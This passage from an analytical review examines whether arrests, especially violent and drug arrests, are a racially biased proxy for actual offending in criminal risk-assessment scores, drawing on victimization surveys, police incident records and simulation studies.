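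For violence, researchers can compare arrests with what victims say. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to police, and about the offender's apparent race. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares the survey's results with national arrest figures. For rape, robbery and aggravated assault together, Black people were 35.9% of the offenders whom victims described and 36.1% of the people arrested. White people were 43.8% of the offenders described and 38.7% of those arrested, a difference that could be due to chance.

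Five years earlier, Skeem and Lowenkamp cited older comparisons of this kind and studies in which people report their own offences. They called violent arrest the most unbiased criterion available.

Beck's comparison is weaker support than it looks, because the survey is small for this purpose. Among crimes that victims said someone had reported to the police, Black people were 42.8% of the offenders, nearly seven points more than their share of arrests, yet that gap was not statistically significant. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate bias in either direction. Hispanic people were 12.0% of the offenders in reported crimes and 21.4% of those arrested, a statistically significant difference, though victims may often fail to recognise that an attacker is Hispanic. National shares can also match while arrest rates differ from city to city.

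Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests for violence are biased too. Part of their evidence is that Black people were 39% of those convicted of violent felonies in 2006, which they read as lower than the share for arrests. But 39% is close to the 36% of arrests in Beck's figures for 2018. The comparison is rough because the years and the lists of crimes differ, but it doesn't show that arrests of Black people were more often weak. They also cite a review of earlier studies in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Those studies cover only suspects whom police had already identified, not offenders whom police never find.

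### Which recorded offences end in arrest

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied that earlier stage in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System. Police forces use this system to record each crime they know about, whether or not they arrest anyone. The entry can include the offender's race even if the offender got away, because victims can describe their attacker.

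The researchers used records from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that reported all their crime this way in 2014. They kept the incidents, about 3.5 million, that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. More than three quarters were simple assaults, the least serious kind. For each race and type of crime, they divided the number of offences that ended in an arrest by the number recorded. The last column of the table shows the average gap when they compared offenders within the same state.

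| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every crime, the opposite of what people worried about biased policing would usually expect. The gap was large for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape.

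Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where the offences happen. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults ended in an arrest, and 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% ended in an arrest, and 57% of the recorded offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. If each city had 1,000 assaults and its police arrested Black and white offenders at exactly the same rate, 37% of the Black offenders and 48% of the white offenders across the two cities would be arrested, because more of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were less common.

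Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. In most of the states, police forces whose cases involved a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, and since most violence is between people of the same race, this would mean fewer arrests of Black offenders. Or people in places with a history of heavy policing may trust officers less and help them less often. The data can't separate the two explanations, and differences in record-keeping could also contribute.

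The researchers then used a regression to adjust for features of the police force and the circumstances of each crime, such as weapons, injuries, the time of day and whether the victim knew the offender. The gap almost disappeared for assault, where white offenders' odds of arrest were 3% to 4% higher, but their odds were still about 27% higher for robbery. There was no significant difference for murder or rape.

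They warn against relying on these figures. If a regression describes the data correctly, its estimate for race should stay about the same when the mix of cases changes, but the estimate moved when they changed the mix. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. A single estimate of the effect of race therefore depends on which crimes are in the sample.

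Homicide gets more police attention than any other crime, yet the chance of an arrest still seems to depend on race, though studies differ on how. Roberts and Lyons (2009), in *Victim-Offender Racial Dyads and Clearance of Lethal and Nonlethal Assault*, found that police were more likely to solve a homicide if the offender was not white, whatever the victim's race. Campedelli (2024) found that US homicides with Black victims were 3.4% to 4.8% less likely to be solved than comparable ones, and that this disparity had grown over time. For violent crime in general, Paintsil (2024), in *Does a Victim's Race Influence Violent Crime Arrest*, calls earlier tests of the victim's influence inconclusive.

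The incident records have serious limits. Some police forces report only part of their data, and a force that leaves out unsolved crimes would seem to have a very high arrest rate. Victims can be mistaken about an attacker. Some people arrested will be innocent, and the records don't show which. The records list most Hispanic people as white. The police never learn of most violent crimes, so the true arrest rates are lower than those in the table.

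For risk scores, the most important gap in the records is that they don't identify offenders. A person's chance of a new arrest within the follow-up window depends on how many offences they commit as well as the chance of arrest for each. Someone who commits three simple assaults in Memphis has about a 59% chance of at least one arrest, if each carries the average 26% chance. Someone who commits one in Nashville has a 54% chance. A score fitted to arrests in both cities would give these two people nearly the same risk. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) instead uses national surveys to simulate the unseen crimes of people with arrest records.

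The PCRA covers all 94 federal court districts, so its data mix places with very different arrest rates. Skeem and Lowenkamp adjusted their margins of error for similarities within districts, but that doesn't correct for arrests missing more crime in one district than in another.

Only about a quarter of recorded rapes ended in an arrest, compared with more than half of aggravated assaults, so a score for violent arrest will understate the danger from people who commit sexual offences. Fogliato and colleagues suggest scores for particular crimes as one remedy, but each score would then predict an even rarer outcome.

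### The price of a rarer outcome

In the PCRA sample, about 8,900 people had a new arrest of any kind and about 2,300 had a violent one. Skeem and Lowenkamp would have needed a sample about five times as large to estimate the violent arrest rate with the same relative precision as the rate for any arrest. Because there were fewer violent arrests, the confidence interval for the racial difference at a given score is about twice as wide for violent arrest as for any arrest.

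This test would be much harder for smaller agencies to run. In the moderate category, 16% of Black people and 14% of white people had a violent arrest. A study would need about 5,000 people of each race in that category alone to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 0.05 threshold. A state with a few thousand people on probation would probably find no significant difference, and its officials could mistake that for evidence of fairness.

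The PCRA ranked people about as well for violent arrest (AUC 0.74) as for any arrest (0.73). The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) gives AUCs from 0.70 to 0.77 for the two outcomes over six months to two years. These tests use tens of thousands of people. A developer with a small sample would have few violent arrests to use in setting the points, so the score would probably be weaker. Even with the PCRA's good ranking, only 21% of people in the high category had a violent arrest, compared with 64% who had an arrest of any kind. COMPAS's violence flag was correct about as rarely.

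Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe this as a choice between plentiful data and scarcer but more meaningful data. Their example is a defendant who is unlikely to hurt anyone but very likely to be arrested again for drug possession. A model trained on all arrests would rate him a high risk, although the judge wants to know his risk of violence.

More data on the wrong outcome won't fix this. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses a simulated example in which police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another. A model that includes where people live predicts arrests better than one that leaves it out, but can predict crime worse. Fogliato's results suggest a similar problem for violence, in the other direction. A model that included location would give a man in Memphis a lower risk score because police there solve fewer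 assaults.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's experiment gives little support to their claim that a fairness constraint can improve predictions of violent crime. Forcing a model trained on the COMPAS data to flag Black and other defendants at nearly equal rates cut its accuracy in predicting rearrest by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. Rearrest may be the wrong measure, as they argue, but the experiment doesn't show that the adjusted model finds violent people any better. Among Black defendants, its false negatives fell from 63 to 2 and its false positives rose from 107 to 250. A model with such modest accuracy could probably do that only by flagging nearly everyone, which would not help a judge.

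They also reject Skeem and Lowenkamp's finding that the PCRA is largely unbiased, on the grounds that it does not treat criminal history as a stand-in for race. This objection does not address the main test, which compared arrest rates between racial groups at the same score. A better objection is that arrests affect both the score and the outcome. If police arrest people in one group more readily, that group's scores and later arrest rates both rise, and the test can show no bias.

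Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipated this. They point out that the PCRA's items on work, drugs and social networks still predict violent arrest after allowing for criminal history. That doesn't settle the matter, since people without jobs may live where police make more arrests. Their stronger reply is that similar scores also predict self-reported offences, which don't depend on an arrest.

### What each side can claim

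Defenders of violent arrests as a measure can claim that the incident records contain no sign of police arresting Black offenders too often for recorded robberies and assaults. Black offenders were arrested less often for these crimes, so the PCRA's small underestimate of Black people's violent risk may be slightly larger if measured against actual offences. An auditor who assumed that all arrest data exaggerate Black offending, and lowered Black people's violence scores to compensate, could therefore make the error worse.

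Critics can claim that violent arrest is not a neutral measure. The chance that an offence leads to arrest varies with the city, the type of crime and the victim's race, and passing the PCRA's test doesn't rule out errors from any of these. The incident records also can't show how many of the arrests were wrongful, so the argument for counting only convictions remains.

Violent arrests are safest for comparing Black and white people who live in the same city. Across Tennessee's 14 main cities, the arrest rate for simple assault varied widely, but the average racial gap within a city was four points. Fogliato and colleagues consider separate scores for each jurisdiction, which would keep the comparison local, but they say most places lack the data. Using violent arrests as the outcome would leave each place with even fewer cases.

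## Estimating the crimes that never lead to an arrest

Police incident records show how often a recorded crime leads to an arrest, but most crimes never enter those records. If the missing crimes are unevenly spread between groups, a score can mislead even when it predicts arrest perfectly.

Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups commit one offence within two years, and the rest commit none. Police arrest the offender in 40% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and they never arrest the wrong person. After two years, 12% of group A and 18% of group B have a new arrest, so a perfectly calibrated arrest score gives the groups those average risks. Group B looks one and a half times as risky as group A, although both groups offend equally often. This error is label bias, which arises when the proxy, here arrest, tracks crime differently in different groups.

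### Why arrest data can't reveal the error

The same arrest rates fit at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Offend, A | Offend, B | Offences leading to arrest, A | Offences leading to arrest, B | New arrest, A | New arrest, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending, unequal chance of arrest | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| Unequal offending, 60% chance of arrest | 20% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
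| Unequal offending, 40% chance of arrest | 30% | 45% | 40% | 40% | 12% | 18% |

An auditor testing the score knows each person's group and score, and whether they had a new arrest. The AUC, the positive predictive value, the false positive rate and the calibration check are all calculated from these three facts. The facts can be identical under every explanation, so the auditor can't use these tests to choose between them. More arrest data would only make the 12% and the 18% more precise. The auditor needs evidence from outside the arrest records, such as a survey of the crimes people have committed or been victims of.

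The error matters most near a cutoff. Take a man from each group, both with a 40% chance of offending. Their chances of arrest are 16% and 24%, so a cutoff of 20% flags only the man from group B.

The same arrest record can stand for different conduct. If people can offend more than once, two arrests represent about five offences in group A and just over three in group B. Jorgensen and colleagues note that evaluators have nonetheless declared many rearrest tools objective because the tools give the same prediction to two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record.

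### Adding simulated crimes to real records

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, published in 2023, describes a way to estimate the crimes that never lead to an arrest. The researchers used court records from 1992 to 2012 for Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Each person in the records has an identification number, which let the researchers assemble individual histories. They drew 10,000 people at random and calculated four scores for each: the new-arrest and violent-arrest scales of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the English reconviction score OGRS3, and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), a point score for bail decisions.

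They first made the usual comparison, matching Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime, and found that the two groups' scores were nearly equal.

Next they estimated how many crimes each group committed by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate, or arrests per crime. They took the arrest rates from two national surveys. For drug offences and drink-driving, they used a survey that asks people about their own conduct. For violent, sexual and property crimes, they used the National Crime Victimization Survey. In a poster about the same project, *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) estimated that among men over 30 who committed drug or drink-driving offences, police arrested Black men about 2.5 times as often as white men.

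Suppose white men and Black men each have 100 drug arrests, and a drug offence leads to arrest 10% of the time for white men and 25% of the time for Black men. The arrests then represent 1,000 offences by white men and 400 by Black men, of which 900 and 300 did not lead to an arrest. The researchers randomly assigned crimes like these, which had led to no arrest, to sampled people of the same race, sex and age band. Everyone in that group had some chance of being assigned each crime, and people with more recent arrests for that type of crime had a higher chance.

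Finally, they matched people again, this time on arrests and simulated crimes together. The table shows how far Black people's scores exceeded those of matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's scoring range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| OGRS3 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| VPRAI | 2.8% | 10.7% |

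The gap grows because the second comparison pairs different people. In the drug example, a white man with one arrest has committed ten offences on average, while a Black man who has committed ten offences has two or three arrests. The tools count what is in the record, so they give the Black man a higher score.

The PSA's new-arrest scale runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% means that Black people score about a third of a point higher, on average, than white people with the same estimated offending. On the VPRAI the gap is about half a point. The OGRS3 result shows how its formula treats Texan records. It can't be applied directly to England, where the formula uses convictions and cautions and the police are different.

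Most of the change was among men. On the new-arrest scale, the gap grew by 8.3 percentage points for men under 30 and 7.1 for older men, but only 3.8 for women 30 and over. For younger women, it grew by 1.7 points, which is within the simulation's noise. The gaps between Hispanic and white people hardly changed. The researchers distrust that result because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate separate arrest rates for them, and Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas database was guessed from surnames.

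### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The main results assume that people with an arrest record committed all of their group's crimes. This is extreme, since some people offend for years without being arrested. The researchers also ran the simulation with that share set as low as 30% and with shares estimated from the data, and they varied how strongly past arrests affect the lottery. The size of the gap between Black and white people depended more on the tool than on these choices, though the estimated shares gave slightly smaller gaps.

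They also had to apply national arrest rates to one county. To test how much this matters, they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. At five times, the gap on the new-arrest scale doubled to 14.2%. They did not test smaller disparities, arguing that these would not increase the harm. That is a weak reason, because readers also need to know how much of the gap would remain if Houston's police treated people more equally than the national average.

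The omission matters most for violent crime. In the police incident records, Black offenders had a lower arrest rate than white offenders for robbery and assault, yet the gap on the violent scale grew fivefold in the simulation. This is probably partly because the scale also gives points for any prior conviction or pending charge, including for drugs. A Black man can therefore get a higher violence score than a white man with the same estimated offending because he has more drug arrests.

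The published margins of error are small, about a quarter of a percentage point on the new-arrest scale, but they come from repeating the simulation five times with different random draws. They don't include errors in the surveys, which miss people in prison and depend on respondents telling the truth.

The study also compares scores with past crimes, although the tools are supposed to predict future ones. The 2022 poster by Zilka and colleagues instead compared the estimated past crimes of people with the same new-arrest score. At low scores, Black people had fewer estimated crimes on average than white people. At high scores, the result depended heavily on how strongly unseen crimes were linked to arrests, which nobody has measured. The poster tried weights of up to 100 for past arrests in the lottery, while the 2023 tests only went up to 10. The finding that arrest records hide a bias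 seems solid for drug offences and drink-driving, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

### When an extra fact makes a score worse

Unseen crime also affects which facts a developer should put into a score. The 2024 version of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* explains why the usual advice to include every available fact can fail when a model predicts a proxy. The usual reason for including everything is that a model can ignore a fact that doesn't help.

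Two hypothetical neighbourhoods have the arrest chances from the first example, 60% in one that police patrol heavily and 40% in the other. In both, half of the people have an 80% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Having no arrest last year is better evidence that someone did not offend in the heavily patrolled area, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. Among people with no arrest last year, about 42% in that area will offend this year, compared with 46% in the other. But 25% of them will be arrested this year, compared with 18% in the other area.

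So among people with the same clean record, those who live in the heavily patrolled area commit less crime on average but are arrested more often. A model that includes the neighbourhood predicts arrests better than one that leaves it out, but it ranks these people in the wrong order by their risk of committing a crime.

The paper proves a general condition under which leaving a fact out of the model gives better predictions of the true outcome. This happens when, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, the fact is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

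A short calculation shows why. Let D be the change in a person's predicted risk when the developer adds the fact, and let Y be 1 if the person commits a crime and 0 if not. If both models predict arrest as well as their facts allow, D averages zero among people who are alike on the other facts, since some predictions go up and others go down. The change in the average squared error, measured against crime, is then:

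change in error = average of D² − 2 × average of (D × Y)

The first term is positive whenever any prediction changes. Adding the fact therefore improves predictions of crime only if it raises them for people who commit more crime, and by enough to outweigh the first term. A fact with a weak correlation in the right direction can still make the score worse. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error, extra information generally helps.

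The researchers also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests. The rearrests were real, but the later crimes had to be simulated, since no record of them exists. The researchers gave each person a chance of offending that depended on age, past arrests and an assumed effect of the area, which they called ρ:

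probability = 1/(1 + exp(1 + age/100 − past arrests/2 − ρ × area))

Here area is 1 for a high-policing district and 0 elsewhere. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending outside a high-policing district. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1. The model without location ranked people by their risk of offending more accurately when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was clearly positive.

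The arrest data can't show which value of ρ is right. The definition of a high-policing area doesn't help either, since a district can have many arrests because it has more police or more crime. The researchers recommend testing a range of plausible assumptions. Many existing tools already leave out location, but the same question arises for any fact that may affect the chance of arrest more than behaviour.

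In medicine, researchers can check predictions against both the proxy and a measure closer to the true outcome. The paper uses data about a programme that offers extra care to patients with complex needs, whom hospitals choose by predicted spending. Spending is a biased proxy for need, because Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally sick white patients. At every programme size, a model that predicted spending from current health alone selected more high-need patients and more Black patients than one that also used past spending and demographics. The result supports the theory, although the public data are partly synthetic to protect privacy.

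### Which arrest records are most misleading

Label bias is more serious for some risk scores than others, depending on which crimes the arrests were for. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the extensive research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They found that most tests of risk scores treat arrest as an unbiased measure, and that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias arrest records add to the scores.

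Some of the most direct evidence comes from studies that combine arrest records with people's own accounts of their crimes. *Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) used Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed young people with serious offences in Philadelphia and Phoenix. The table compares Black and white subjects with the same number of arrests. The last column, calculated from the percentages in the middle column, shows how many times as likely an offence was to lead to arrest if the subject was Black rather than white.

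| Type of offence | Fewer offences by Black subjects | Relative chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Drink- or drug-driving | 56% | 2.3 |
| Property | 53% | 2.1 |
| Violent | 30% | 1.4 |
| Drugs | 23% | 1.3 |

Hispanic subjects had committed 46% fewer driving offences and 19% fewer drug offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests.

These figures would be too high if Black subjects admitted to a smaller share of their crimes than white subjects did. Grunwald tested for this and found little sign of it, except possibly for drug dealing. The violent figure points in the opposite direction from the police incident records, but those records leave out crimes that police never heard about, which the Pathways subjects could report. The subjects were also young people who had already been through the courts, so the percentages may not apply to adults on bail or leaving prison.

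Drug arrests have the smallest gap in the table, although they are the usual example of bias. That may be because police already watched young people with serious records closely, whatever their race. Other research finds a larger problem. Mitchell and Caudy, in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, tested common explanations for the racial gap in drug arrests and found that differences in drug offending and other offending did not explain it. Research in Seattle, cited in the kitchen-sink paper, found that by concentrating on certain areas, police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did.

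The size of the racial gap in arrests for a crime does not show how biased those arrests are. Mayson calculated in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 law review article, that the 2017 national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category except drink-driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. Drink-driving has one of the smallest racial gaps in arrests but the largest bias in the Pathways data.

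Dividing the ratio of Black to white arrest rates by Black offenders' relative chance of arrest gives a rough estimate of the difference in offending. For drink-driving, the arrest ratio is less than two and the relative chance of arrest is 2.3. The result is below one, so Black people would be committing the offence less often than white people. For serious violence, Mayson reports arrest rates at least three times as high for Black people in every year from 1980 to 2012. Dividing three by a relative chance of arrest of 1.4 gives an offending ratio of about two. These calculations apply figures from a few hundred young offenders to the whole country, so they show only that the two kinds of crime could differ in this way.

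### Distorted arrests and real differences in offending

Mayson distinguishes the two possible causes of a racial gap in arrests. Either the groups commit a crime at the same rate and enforcement or reporting distorts the record, or they commit it at different rates. The two causes need different remedies, but many people arguing about risk scores assume one without saying so.

If the arrest data are distorted, a developer should look for an outcome that represents the crime more fairly, rather than predict "any arrest" because those data are easier to get. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* recommends adjusting the score for the distortion as well, for instance by giving less weight to past arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest probably differs a great deal between groups. If no correction is possible, Mayson would stop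 using the data to predict the crime.

Replacing the score with a judge's opinion doesn't remove the distortion either, because judges read the same arrest records, and a score at least makes the disparity visible.

If the groups really offend at different rates, equalizing their scores hides a real risk. Mayson describes an experiment by the statistician Richard Berk, who adjusted data on juvenile offenders so that an algorithm would predict violent rearrest at equal rates for Black and white young people. The resulting algorithm missed 92% of the white juveniles who were rearrested for a violent crime and 98% of the Black ones. Most violence is between people of the same race, so the victims of the missed crimes would be disproportionately Black.

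In the example at the start of this section, equalising the two groups' scores would be right if both groups offend at 30%. If group A really offends at 20% and group B at 30%, the same adjustment would understate group B's risk. Arrest records alone can't show which is the case.

Mayson attributes real differences in crime rates to social and economic inequality, not to any innate tendency. The Sentencing Project, an American research and advocacy group, likewise points to the concentrated poverty that segregation, discrimination and disinvestment have produced in Black, Latino and American Indian communities. The differences also depend on the type of crime. For example, white men are over-represented in high-value financial crime because they hold most senior jobs in finance. Where crime rates really differ, Mayson would keep the risk estimate but respond to a high score with support instead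 of detention where possible.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai start from a different assumption. They write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist. But without such data, the assumption of equal offending lacks support too. For serious violence there is some evidence of a difference, because the Black share of the offenders whom victims described in the national survey was nearly three times the Black share of the population. Their assumption is easier to defend for drug offences. Mayson takes no position on whether racial gaps in violent arrests reflect real differences in offending.

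Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call the racial bias in arrest records very difficult to measure because it depends so much on the type of crime and the place. They also warn that police intelligence reports, a proposed supplement to arrest data, may add to the racial bias already in the arrests, although the reports can help with serious organised crime.

Better estimates would need a long-term study that records both the crimes and the arrests of a large group of adults, ideally in the places that use the scores. The Pathways study did this for young offenders in two cities, but no one has yet done it for adults. Mayson accepts that for some crimes it may be impossible to tell racial distortion from real differences, and argues that a risk should not justify detention or other coercion if nobody can measure it without racial distortion.
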